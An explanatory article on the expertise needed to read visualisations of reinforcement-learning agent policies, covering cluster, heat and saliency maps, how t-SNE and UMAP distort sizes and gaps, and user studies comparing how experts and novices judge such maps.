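# Expertise and training needed to interpret visualisations of AI agent policies

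## Policy visualisations and the people who read them

A policy visualisation is a picture that shows how a trained AI agent behaves, or why it chooses the actions it does. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, and its policy is the rule that determines the action from the observation. In most recent work the policy is a neural network, which contains far too many numbers for anyone to tell what it will do by reading them. Researchers therefore draw pictures such as scatter plots of the situations an agent has met, grids coloured by the agent's estimate of how well it will do, and coloured overlays on the game screen it observes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and counted 32 that produce such overlays, but only three that map a network's internal representation of its situations.

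Much less research has examined whether people read the visualisations correctly. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey of 74 papers on explaining AI agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

### An agent that plays Breakout

The old Atari game Breakout is simple enough to introduce the terms. A wall of bricks lines the top of the screen, a ball bounces below it, and the player slides a paddle along the bottom to keep the ball in play. In the version that *IxDRL* (2023) describes, the agent has five lives and four actions: left, right, fire and do nothing. The situation at a given moment is the *state*. A single frame does not show which way the ball is travelling, so *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) gave its network the last four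 frames together, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The *reward* was the change in the game score, and the network was not given the rules. It learned by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with adjustments that favour actions that bring more reward over time.

"Over time" has an exact meaning. The agent learns to maximise the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at this step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ (the discount factor) a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a brick that breaks a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a brick that breaks at once. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the return it can expect if it takes that action first. For the best possible policy, Q-values obey a rule known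 as the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The Q-value of action a in state s equals the immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. Mnih and colleagues trained the network until its outputs roughly satisfied that equation. The network has one output per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest output, apart from occasional random moves for exploration.

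Value and Q-value are different from the score. A good Breakout player digs a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces above the bricks and destroys many of them with little risk. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) found in *Graying the black box* that their agent's value estimates rose while it dug and peaked when the tunnel opened, just before the score rises quickly. The estimates can also be wrong. In the same study, the network misjudged the value of states at the start of games.

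### Three kinds of picture

In a *cluster map*, each dot is a state, and nearby dots are, if the method has worked, states that the network represents in similar ways. Colour shows one further quantity, often value. Zahavy and colleagues recorded 120,000 game states and the *embedding* of each, which is the 512 numbers that represent it in the network's last hidden layer. They then reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together. On their Breakout map, the states in which the agent digs its tunnel lie in three clusters, which differ by the ball's position and direction, and the states after the tunnel opens lie in four others. Researchers use cluster maps to study which situations the network treats as alike and whether its play falls into phases.

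A *heat map* uses colour to show a quantity over a space, usually one the reader already knows, such as the floor plan of a maze. In Taxi, a standard exercise, a cab on a 5 by 5 grid has to collect a passenger and deliver them. Saulières reprints a map of Taxi that colours each cell by how confident the agent is of reaching it later. Other heat maps show value or a count of past visits. Heat maps like these show where the agent goes or where it expects to do well. Taxi has 500 states but only 25 cells, so each cell stands for 20 states, and the mapmaker must decide whether to average over the passenger's location or hold it fixed.

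A *saliency map* is a heat map over the agent's input that marks the parts of the screen where a change would most affect the network's output. An example from Iyer and colleagues, which Saulières reprints, shows Ms. Pac-Man at a moment when the agent chooses to move right. Ms. Pac-Man herself and the pills along the corridor to her right are dark, which marks them as important, while the icon for a remaining life is white. The map explains one choice in one state, whereas a cluster map covers thousands of states at a glance. A reader who wants to learn the agent's strategy from saliency maps therefore has to watch a long series of them.

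### What a reader may already know

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that the common practice of placing readers on a single scale from novice to expert hides what they actually know. They divide knowledge by type (formal, from textbooks; instrumental, from using tools; personal, from experience) and by context (machine learning, the field the data come from, the wider social setting). For visualisations of agents, a coarser division into four kinds is enough, and one of the four is skill at testing causes, which their grid does not single out.

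Readers first need to know how reinforcement learning works. On Zahavy and colleagues' map of Pacman, the states that contain a bonus box worth 100 points have a low value. The researchers attribute this to their training set-up, which capped every reward at 1, so the box was worth no more to the agent than an ordinary dot. A newcomer might instead conclude that the agent has not noticed the box. Small differences between values can also mislead. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2022) presents PolicyExplainer, an interface that colours each available action by its Q-value. In its Taxi example the passenger waits to the south, yet south scores only slightly higher than north or east. The gap is small because a wrong move adds only the few steps it takes to come back. It looks like hesitation, although the policy picks south regardless.

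Readers also need to know how a picture was computed. Colour conventions alone can mislead them. In the Ms. Pac-Man picture above, dark marks what is important, whereas *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) uses a blue tint for what matters to the part of the network that chooses actions and a red tint for what matters to the part that estimates value. A reader who does not know this will treat blue and red as showing the same kind of importance.

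Interpreting a visualisation can also require knowledge of the agent's environment or the field it works in. In Seaquest, another Atari game, the player loses a life if the submarine surfaces without a rescued diver, and a few pixels show whether one is aboard. A reader who has never played cannot tell that those pixels ought to matter. One of the agents in PolicyExplainer recommends drugs for HIV patients from six measurements, including counts of infected cells, and only someone who knows the disease can judge whether a recommendation makes sense.

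The fourth kind, knowing how to test a claim about cause, is easy to overlook because a picture can be mistaken for the test. Zahavy and colleagues saw saliency on the score display in several games and took this as evidence that the network bases its estimates on those pixels. They thought this might explain why the Breakout agents of the day stalled at about 450 of 896 points, roughly where a second wall replaces the first and only the score distinguishes the two. They suggested investigating this by training an agent that never sees the score, but left that for later work. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a related *intervention*, a deliberate change to the input, on networks that predict reward instead of playing. When the researchers removed the score, the Breakout network's output stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became much noisier. These networks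 were not policies, so the result does not settle the earlier claim, but it shows that the effect of removing the score can differ between games and that it takes an experiment to find out.

Readers have these four in different combinations. A developer who trained the agent has the first, normally the second, and enough of the third to have set up the task. Whether developers test causes depends more on habit than on training. An auditor should be strong on the fourth but may be weak on the rest. Suresh and colleagues note that auditors could want as much detail about single decisions as developers do, while knowing less about machine learning. A domain specialist, like the three HIV and vaccine researchers who reviewed PolicyExplainer, has the third and usually lacks the first two, but may have learned some of the fourth at work. Suresh and colleagues cite a study in which medical practitioners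 could list test cases for an AI assistant by drawing on their experience with other clinical technology. A layperson may have none of the four, or may have the third from playing a lot of Ms. Pac-Man.

Studies also differ widely in whom they call "non-experts". Mishra and colleagues' non-experts in reinforcement learning include ten computer science graduate students. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reports on online crowd workers, 147 in one study and 50 in another, who on average rated their own AI proficiency as low. Findings about one group may not hold for the other.

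### What counts as reading correctly

To measure how well someone reads a visualisation, a researcher needs a question with a known right answer. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) collects several. The simplest is to ask what the agent will do next. In *RACCER* (2023), participants studied ten states per agent with explanations, then saw ten states without any and predicted the action in each. Researchers can easily check the answers by running the policy. But people can guess well when there are few actions to choose from. An agent may also take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a person who predicts one correctly may still know little about where the agent is heading.

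Goal identification is at the other extreme. Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different reward (for eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as fast as possible), and asked 100 participants which goal the agent was pursuing. The right answer is known because the researchers wrote the rewards, and random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

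Strategy lies between the two and is harder to score. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) scored the *mental models* of 124 non-experts, meaning their own accounts of how an agent works. Any such scoring involves some human judgement. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective method for establishing even an agent's "true" sub-goal, which is what it is trying to achieve over the next few moves.

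The remaining tests ask the reader to choose the more robust of two agents or to find a fault. Greydanus and colleagues used both tests with agents they had deliberately made flawed by adding pixels to the screen that revealed a strong player's next move. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 online participants looked for the causes of an agent's failures. Finding faults is the test closest to what developers and auditors need visualisations for.

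Gyevnar and Towers recommend a comparison with people who see no explanation, whatever the test. Everyone has expectations about how a game of Pac-Man goes, and those can raise or lower a score independently of the picture. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, 33 of the 70 participants were in such a control group.

Many researchers ask people how well they understood, which is easier than testing them. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports both measures: participants predicted whether the agent would go up or down, then rated the explanations on five-point scales for qualities including understandability, satisfaction and trust. Ratings are opinions, and Gyevnar and Towers warn that the wording of a question and the mix of participants can shift them. Towers and colleagues also found that self-rated ease and understanding did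 not correlate with accuracy. Ratings therefore cannot replace a test score, but they are worth collecting alongside one because the comparison identifies people who are confident and wrong.

### The claim about the untrained eye

Greydanus and colleagues raised the concern in 2018 that only specialists can understand some visualisations of agent policies. They wrote that the explanations of Zahavy and colleagues emphasise t-SNE clusters and state-action statistics that are "uninformative to those without a machine learning background", because a reader must first understand expert concepts such as embeddings. They wanted explanations that come directly from the policy and suit "the untrained eye", and they offered saliency maps.

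The claim covers only their own saliency method, which blurs patches of the screen, because their list of tools that non-experts find difficult includes older saliency maps based on the network's gradients. Their 31 students watched agents with and without saliency maps, but none of them saw a cluster map. The paper's view of cluster maps is plausible, but it rests on the judgement of four researchers, with no data from readers. Saulières likewise describes four of the five visual toolkits in his survey as designed for experts, but that describes the intended users rather than who can read the toolkits.

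One open question is whether people without training read saliency maps more accurately than cluster maps, or whether saliency maps only look easier because they overlay a screen anyone can recognise. Another is whether expertise protects readers from wrong conclusions. The researchers who traced Breakout agents' trouble to the score display were specialists in reinforcement learning and had computed the saliency maps themselves.

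## How cluster maps of agent states are made

A cluster map is a picture with named regions, made from a large table of numbers with one row per state. Zahavy and colleagues ran their Atari agents, recorded the networks' activations, compressed them, projected them onto two dimensions, coloured the resulting dots and named the groups. This procedure is still close to common practice. The analyst makes choices at every step, and few of them are visible in the finished picture.

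### From a running agent to a table of numbers

A map can only contain states that the agent visits, and a well-trained agent may visit a narrow range of them. To widen that range, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) had their agents act at random one time in five while collecting states for *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*.

At each step the researchers save the network's activations, which are the outputs of its internal units. Zahavy and colleagues made their embeddings from the last hidden layer, which the network uses to compute its Q-values. Two states with nearly the same activations there get nearly the same Q-values, however different the frames look. An earlier layer would give a different map, probably one that groups states more by how the screen looks.

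A small maze in the same study shows why the choice of numbers used to describe each state matters. The agent walks to a ball and comes back, and the two routes overlap on the floor plan. Grouping states by position mixed the outward trip with the return. The researchers then replaced the position of every return state with its mirror image, outside the original maze, and the groups separated. A trained network can learn a representation that separates such states on its own, which is why the maps use activations instead of screen positions.

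The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the rows of the table differ most and describes each state by its position along the first few. Zahavy and colleagues reduced 512 dimensions to 50. This reduces computing time and noise, but it can also change the map, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) warn in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 specialists. The risk is greatest when the discarded directions held much of the variation. A distinction that the network encodes only faintly could be lost at this step, before the map is drawn.

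### How t-SNE and UMAP place the dots

The method that van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* does not try to reproduce distances. It turns distances into probabilities of being neighbours, then searches for a flat arrangement with similar probabilities. For a state i with embedding xᵢ, the probability of picking state j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), with k running over all states except i

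The numerator falls with distance along a bell curve, and the bandwidth σᵢ sets how fast it falls. The denominator makes the probabilities around each state add up to 1. Because p(j|i) and p(i|j) can differ, t-SNE combines them into one number per pair, where n is the number of states:

pᵢⱼ = ( p(j|i) + p(i|j) ) / 2n

On the map, where the two states have positions yᵢ and yⱼ, a different curve gives the probability:

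qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs k ≠ l

The algorithm then moves the dots a little at a time to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ log( pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ )

This measure directly penalises separating close neighbours, but not placing unrelated states side by side. If the map separates two neighbours, so that p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the pair adds 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. If it places two unrelated states together, so that p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the term is about −0.02. The second pair still does some harm, because the q's must add up to 1 and its larger share leaves less for real neighbours. A t-SNE map is therefore much better evidence about which states are close together than about how the map is arranged overall.

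The curve used on the map also has a longer tail than the bell curve. Before the weights are scaled to sum to 1, the bell curve gives a weight of 0.011 at a distance of three bandwidths, while the map's curve falls to that weight only at a distance of 9.4. Pairs that are moderately far apart in the original data can therefore end up very far apart on the map. This stops the dots from crowding into the middle and helps to produce the clean white gaps that make t-SNE maps attractive.

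The analyst sets the *perplexity*, and the program searches for the bandwidth σᵢ that produces it around each state. Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each state. It is calculated as 2 to the power of the entropy (in bits) of the neighbour probabilities, so if 30 states each have a probability of 1/30 and all others have zero, the perplexity is 30. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) gives the usual range as 5 to 50.

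Exact t-SNE compares every pair of points, so it becomes very slow beyond a few thousand points. Zahavy and colleagues had 120,000 states, which form about 7.2 billion pairs, and therefore used a faster approximation, which *Barnes-Hut-SNE* (2013) describes.

UMAP, the main alternative to t-SNE, also works from lists of near neighbours. De Bodt and colleagues compare both methods to a physical system in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other until the forces balance. UMAP has the stronger attraction, which makes its clusters tighter and better separated. If a UMAP map shows crisper groups than a t-SNE map of the same agent, the difference therefore comes from the method and gives the reader no new information about the agent.

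Both methods can produce different layouts on different runs. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) ran UMAP repeatedly on the internal states of two language models, GPT-2 and LLaMa. The GPT-2 plots were very stable, but the LLaMa plots sometimes contained a few stray points that squeezed everything else into a small area.

### Sizes, gaps and clumps

A large cluster on a t-SNE map does not necessarily hold more varied states than a small one, though readers naturally assume it does. For example, if a state has three others around it at distances 1, 2 and 3, a bandwidth of 1 gives weights of 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. The resulting probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the perplexity is about 1.7. If all the distances are ten times larger, the program needs a bandwidth of 10 to keep the same perplexity. Each distance divided by its bandwidth is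 then the same as before, so the probabilities are unchanged and the difference in scale is lost before t-SNE places any dots.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) demonstrate the effect in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* with two artificial clouds of points. One cloud was ten times as spread out as the other, but the two came out at about the same size on the maps. On an agent's map, the number of dots in a cluster still shows how many recorded states fell there, but the area they cover does not show how varied those states were.

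The gaps between clusters have a similar problem. *Cluster and then Embed* notes that many programs set p(j|i) to zero unless j is among the 3 × perplexity states nearest to i, which is the nearest 90 at a perplexity of 30. If two well-separated clusters contain several hundred states each, no state in one has a neighbour in the other, so every probability between them is zero and would still be zero if the clusters were twice as far apart.

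Wattenberg and colleagues mapped three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities, the clusters looked equally spaced. At a perplexity of 50, the distances were about right, probably because each point had only 49 others in its own cluster, so the bandwidth had to extend to the other clusters. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried worked. Clusters on an Atari map can hold thousands of states, so the distance between the tunnel-digging states and the game-over states in Breakout may be an artefact of the layout.

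A cluster map can show a sharper boundary than the data contain. De Bodt and colleagues give an example from genetics, in which a child of parents from different continents may appear inside one population's cluster instead of between two. A state halfway between two phases of a game could be misplaced in the same way.

The clusters on a map may not exist in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 random points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions, and mapping them with a perplexity of 2 produced dramatic clusters. At that setting, t-SNE considers only about two neighbours per point, so it groups points that are close by chance and spreads the rest apart. At a perplexity of 30, the same points formed an even cloud, so it helps to draw the map at several perplexities.

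The opposite error is to see no clusters and conclude that the network does not distinguish the states. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) notes that information can be present in a network without forming clear clusters on the map. The study used a small network that predicts patterns on grids of cells, not an agent. It compressed 128 activations to 50 dimensions with PCA and then to two with t-SNE.

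### Colouring and naming: Atari and a drone

Without colour, the dots on a cluster map look alike. *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (Luo, Green and colleagues, 2018) mapped camera images from three policies for a simulated drone that collects cubes, and coloured each image by the action the policy took. A good policy produced patches of one colour, while a barely trained policy produced scattered colours. A third, which the researchers had deliberately trained to ignore cubes on the left, had no patches in the colour for "left". Almost anyone can read that map with the colour key, although a count of actions would have revealed the same fault. Finding the cause was harder because it required knowledge of how such policies learn. The researchers attributed the missing action to a learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) that was too high.

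Zahavy and colleagues needed far more information about the game. Their maps had no labels, so they wrote code to extract features from each frame and used these to colour and filter the dots. For Breakout, the features included the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks and whether a tunnel existed, which the code approximated by looking for a clear column. Clicking on a dot opened its game frame. The researchers then marked groups of dots by hand and described what the states in each group had in common.

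| Step | What Zahavy and colleagues did | Knowledge it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Saved the last hidden layer | The network: what that layer feeds |
| Flatten | Used PCA, then t-SNE | t-SNE: settings and distortions |
| Colour | Wrote features such as oxygen level or remaining bricks | The game: what could matter to a player |
| Group | Marked clusters by hand | The game and t-SNE: whether a gap reflects a real difference |
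| Name | Compared frames within each cluster | The game: what the player is doing |
| Explain | Traced odd value estimates to the training set-up | The network: how it handles rewards and the first frames |
| Simplify | Built a decision model from the clusters | Reinforcement learning and t-SNE |

In Breakout, one cluster came from a bug in the emulator, the software that runs the game, which let the ball pass through a tunnel still blocked by bricks. The network gave these states a high value, as it did for states with a finished tunnel. The researchers took this as a sign that the network represents how the game behaves as well as how it looks. When they coloured the map by time, they found that the agent kept returning to states with only a few bricks left, where the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any of them.

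The map of Seaquest split mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver. This split does not show that the agent had learned to rescue divers, though a reader could interpret it that way. The researchers knew that rescued divers bring large bonuses, so they also checked the values and found that these did not rise when a diver was available or aboard. The agent never collected more than two divers, whereas the bonus requires six, and it scored about 5,000 points against roughly 100,000 for human experts. The researchers found from the recorded positions, without using the map, that the agent also never took the submarine into the bottom third of the screen.

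For Pacman, they inferred from the clusters that the agent collected the bottom-left bonus brick first, then those at the top right, bottom right and top left. They checked this order against a histogram, made without t-SNE, of when the agent collected each brick. It showed that the agent collected them at very specific times and in a specific order.

The opening states lay in small regions of their own on the map and had wrong values, which knowledge of the game alone could not explain. The network takes several past frames as input, and because there are none at the start, the program fills the gap with zeros. The researchers suspected that this padding caused the wrong values and proposed repeating the first frame instead, but they left testing this for later.

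The researchers also built an automatic version of the analysis, the Semi Aggregated Markov Decision Process. It replaces the recorded states with 15 to 25 groups, and single moves with "skills", which are passages from one group to another. A clustering algorithm assigned each state to the group with the nearest centre, taking into account the states just before and after it so that a brief detour would not count as a change of group. The result is a flow chart with an averaged game frame for each group and a probability on each arrow. The researchers dropped arrows with a probability below 0.1 and found that this approximation worked well.

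The clustering algorithm received the two t-SNE coordinates and the value estimate for each state. De Bodt and colleagues advise against this kind of step because any distortion in the map carries over into the analysis. Zahavy and colleagues had also tried clustering the activations without t-SNE, but kept the map coordinates because using them was fast and gave "nice results".

The researchers' checks partly support the model they chose. It beat 10,000 models with random groups on all four of their criteria, though this is a weak test. Its values were also close to the network's own estimates, but some agreement was to be expected because value was one of the three inputs. The most useful check used 60 new runs per game. The researchers flagged a run once its transitions looked more like those of low-scoring runs than those of high-scoring ones. The average score of the unflagged runs was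 higher than the average of all runs by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman, which shows that the model could pick out poor runs in at least two of the games. The researchers describe this method as an "eject button" for handing control to a person, but nobody took over in the experiment.

### Choosing the clearest picture

Researchers may be tempted to choose a perplexity because it produces tidy clusters, and Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) are unusually open about how they chose theirs. In *Adversarial Policies*, they trained agents to beat simulated humanoid robots at games such as blocking a runner. Their blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions, never stood up, and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. To find out why, they recorded 128 activations from the network of the victim (the agent under attack) while it faced different opponents.

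They drew t-SNE maps at perplexities of 5, 10, 20, 50, 75, 100, 250 and 1000, and kept 250 because it gave the "clearest visualization" with a moderate number of distinct clusters. The number of clusters on the published map therefore depends partly on what they found clear. They used numerical criteria to choose the number of components in a separate mixture model, which estimates how probable a set of activations is. They compared models with 5 to 80 components by how well each predicted activations not used to fit it, and by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises needless complexity. Twenty components did best in most cases.

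This difference affects how much readers can trust their two findings. They report that the adversary pushes the victim's activations far outside the normal range. The map shows a clear separation, but the finding doesn't depend on it, because the mixture model, fitted to play against a normal opponent, also gave the activations under attack the lowest probability of all. They also report that these activations are "more widely dispersed" than those that a random opponent causes, and for this they rely on the map. The claim may well be true, but t-SNE evens out spread, so a wide scatter on the map is poor evidence for it. Supporting it requires comparing distances among the original 128-number lists.

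The best evidence for their explanation is an experiment in which they replaced the victim's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical position. The victim had lost 86% of games when it could see the adversary, but it won 99% after this change.

Numerical scores could also guide the choice of map. In *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026), a language model adjusted t-SNE for data on human kidney cells. It started at a perplexity of 30, received scores for distorted distances and weak separation between known cell types, and ended at 80. Scoring makes the choice easier to repeat, but someone still has to pick the scores, and a score for separation favours the same tidy-looking maps that people are drawn to.

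### Training a network to form clusters

Zhang and colleagues instead made the map part of the agent. They objected that t-SNE layouts change from run to run, and that Atari's fixed scenes make it hard to tell whether a network groups states by meaning or by similar pixels. So they used four Procgen games, which generate new levels for every episode.

In one method, the agent's network has a small extra part that reduces each state's features to two coordinates during training. As in t-SNE, the training preserves neighbour probabilities, but it calculates them with the same curve for the original features and the two coordinates. Eight reference points divide the plane into clusters, and each state belongs to the cluster of its nearest point. The policy then receives the cluster's number as an additional input. The agents learned about as well as ordinary ones.

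When the researchers halved the number of states or changed the random seed, the t-SNE map changed drastically, while the trained map kept every remaining state in place. The trained map is therefore better for comparing pictures of one agent, but this result does not show that a second agent, trained from scratch, would form the same eight groups.

Some evidence suggests that the clusters reflect more than appearance. In Ninja, the average pixel difference between a state and its cluster's mean image rose from 88 in an untrained network to 142 in a trained one, though in Jumper it rose only from 105 to 110. Zhang and colleagues also claim that agents form such clusters inherently, but their design makes this hard to judge. They report that the extra training makes the clusters denser, both in the network's own features and on the map. A t-SNE map of an ordinary agent showed no clear clusters.

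The researchers hired 15 people to evaluate the clusters. Each person spent 50 minutes on video clips from two of three games, sorted by cluster, and rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Average agreement that the clips in a cluster showed the same skill was 4.24 for Jumper, 4.10 for FruitBot and 4.30 for Ninja. Average agreement ranged from 4.16 to 4.36 that the clips matched the researchers' description, and from 4.10 to 4.50 that the skills helped in understanding the game and the AI's decisions.

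The evaluators rated clips that came with ready-made descriptions, so they never had to interpret a map or predict anything. The procedure also included no clips with wrong descriptions to test whether the evaluators would object. People often find a plausible description convincing, so a mixed set of clips might have scored quite well too.

A cluster's name can fit most of its clips and still be wrong, as the researchers found in their own analysis. In Jumper, the agent looks for a carrot with the help of a radar in the corner of the screen. The researchers described one cluster as "touching the carrot below", then noticed that some of its states had no carrot in view. They took a frame from the cluster that did show a carrot and erased the carrot. The network still assigned the frame to the same cluster, which suggests that the group depends on the radar, though they tested only one frame.

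### Maps of language-model agents

Researchers have begun to draw similar maps for agents that run on language models. Several recent studies report measurements separately from the maps. *Identity as Attractor* (2026) recorded activations from Llama 3.1 8B for a description of one agent's identity, for paraphrases of it, and for descriptions of other agents as controls. At all three layers examined, the t-SNE maps show the description and its paraphrases (the identity group) together and the controls apart. The maps cannot show how far apart the groups are in the original activations. There, the average distance between the groups was about 2.5 times the distance within the identity group at layer 8, and about 3.2 times at layer 24.

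*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. It plots the path of the reasoning with t-SNE, UMAP and other methods, but computes every reported measure on the original vectors.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) groups steps of a task by what agents do and observe, not by the activations of the network that chooses the actions. It represents each step as a vector and clusters the vectors without first reducing their dimensions. Each task becomes a graph in which successful and failed attempts follow different routes. The algorithm determines the number of groups, but the researchers set the minimum group size at five steps. Steps that fit nowhere go into a single outlier group, which a reader could mistake for a distinct kind of situation.

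*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids meaningless distances by defining each axis. Its plots show a language model's outputs over repeated rounds of a task. The horizontal axis is the round. Each cluster has its own baseline, and a dot's height above it shows how much that round's output differs from the cluster's typical content. Gaps along the horizontal axis mark rounds that belong to no cluster. Readers still need to know that the order of the baselines doesn't indicate similarity, and that the researchers can enlarge the vertical offsets to make small differences visible.

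## How experts and novices read cluster maps

The main studies of how people read cluster maps used general data, such as handwritten characters, artificial shapes and laboratory measurements, not the states of an agent. Some of their findings also apply to maps of agent states, because t-SNE processes the 512 numbers that represent a Breakout state the same way as 512 measurements of a cell. A reader who trusts the gaps between clusters can therefore make the same mistake on either map. The studies' error rates are less likely to apply, because a reader of an agent's map can often catch a mistake by opening the game frame behind a dot and seeing what happened just before and after it.

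### Choosing the most useful map

Researchers who propose a new projection method often print its map beside those of rival methods and invite readers to conclude that theirs is better. Lewis, van der Maaten and de Sa (2012), in *A Behavioral Investigation of Dimensionality Reduction*, tested whether people agree when they judge maps this way. Their five experts were three graduate students and two faculty members with detailed knowledge of dimensionality reduction, the family of methods that includes PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. Their 31 novices were undergraduates with no specific knowledge of it. The experts and 15 of the novices read a description of each dataset and saw pictures of the data. The other 16 novices received no information about the data.

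For each of seven datasets, participants saw nine scatter plots on one screen, each made with a different technique, and chose the two most useful and the one least useful. The researchers left "useful" undefined because naming a task such as classification would have steered people towards plots with separate clusters. They had also tried a range of settings for each technique and kept the plot with the highest *trustworthiness*, so participants did not have to spot badly tuned plots. Trustworthiness measures how many of a point's nearest neighbours in the data are still its nearest neighbours on the map.

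The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of pairs of raters who gave a plot the same rating, averaged over all plots, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Everyone rated two plots in nine as useful, one as least useful and six as neither, so two people choosing at random would agree on about 51% of plots. The experts' kappa was 0.39, so pairs of experts agreed on about 70% of plots. Kappa was −0.28 for the novices without information about the data and −0.40 for those with it.

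Lewis and colleagues concluded that novices disagreed with one another more than random raters would, but the negative kappa values cannot support this. In a large group with only three ratings to choose from, many pairs are bound to agree, and the standard kappa for n raters cannot fall below −1/(n − 1). For groups of 15 or 16, that limit is about −0.07. The published values are lower, so they must come from a different calculation or an error. The researchers' description of the raw ratings is easier to interpret. The uninformed novices' choices were scattered, while the informed novices concentrated on fewer plots but disagreed about whether these were the useful or the useless ones. Overall, the results show that the experts agreed to a fair degree and that the novices showed little sign of agreeing.

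In a second experiment, the same people compared nine t-SNE maps of each dataset, with the maps ranging from strongly clustered to gradual. The experts preferred clustered maps for some datasets and gradual ones for others. The novices overwhelmingly chose the more clustered maps as least useful, regardless of dataset, though they chose maps from both extremes as useful. In the first experiment, the informed novices had preferred plots that filled more of the space, which had little effect on the experts' ratings.

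Information about the data did help novices in one case. The Swiss roll is an artificial dataset shaped like a rolled-up sheet, so its points change gradually along the sheet and form no groups. The t-SNE plot made it look fairly clustered. Novices who knew the shape rated that plot much more negatively than those who did not, even though they had no training in t-SNE. A keen Breakout player might similarly object to a map that splits one continuous phase of the game in two.

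### Agreement is not accuracy

Five experts from one institution could agree because they had learned the same conventions, or because they recognised each technique by its typical look. To show that the experts were also right, the researchers needed an outside standard, and trustworthiness was the only one they had. In the first experiment, the experts' choices of useful plots correlated with trustworthiness at 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation in those choices. The correlations for the two novice groups were −0.08 and −0.09, both close to zero.

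In the second experiment, the experts agreed almost as well as before (kappa was 0.35), but their ratings did not correlate strongly with trustworthiness or any other measured feature. Experts can therefore agree even when their ratings do not closely follow this measure of quality, although the t-SNE maps may have differed too little in trustworthiness to show a correlation.

Trustworthiness is also a narrow standard because it covers only near neighbours. A person could choose the most trustworthy map every time and still misread the white space between two clusters as a measure of how different they are. The participants never had to say what a plot showed, how many groups it contained or which groups were alike. The study is good evidence that training changes which maps people prefer, but much weaker evidence that experts interpret them correctly.

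### Misuse in published research

Published papers are another source of evidence about experts, because they record which method the researchers chose and what they used it for. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers from visual analytics, a field that builds interactive graphics for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. The review sorted the uses of the maps into seven tasks and drew on earlier benchmarks and user studies to judge which methods suited each. In one of those user studies, by Xia and colleagues, participants identified clusters most accurately with t-SNE and UMAP, but compared the distances between clusters more accurately with methods such as PCA.

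The table applies the seven tasks to the map of Breakout states described earlier. MDS is multidimensional scaling, an older method that preserves the distances between all pairs of points as closely as possible.

| Task | Example for the Breakout map | Better suited methods |
|---|---|---|
| Find neighbours | Which states are most like this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Find outliers | Which states belong to no group? | t-SNE, UMAP |
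| Find clusters | Do the tunnel-digging states form groups? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Compare points | How different are these two states? | PCA, MDS |
| Compare classes | How clearly do "left" states separate from "right" states? | PCA, MDS |
| Compare distances between clusters | Is tunnel-digging closer to the opening or to the end of the game? | PCA, MDS |
| Compare densities | Which group holds the most varied states? | PCA, MDS |

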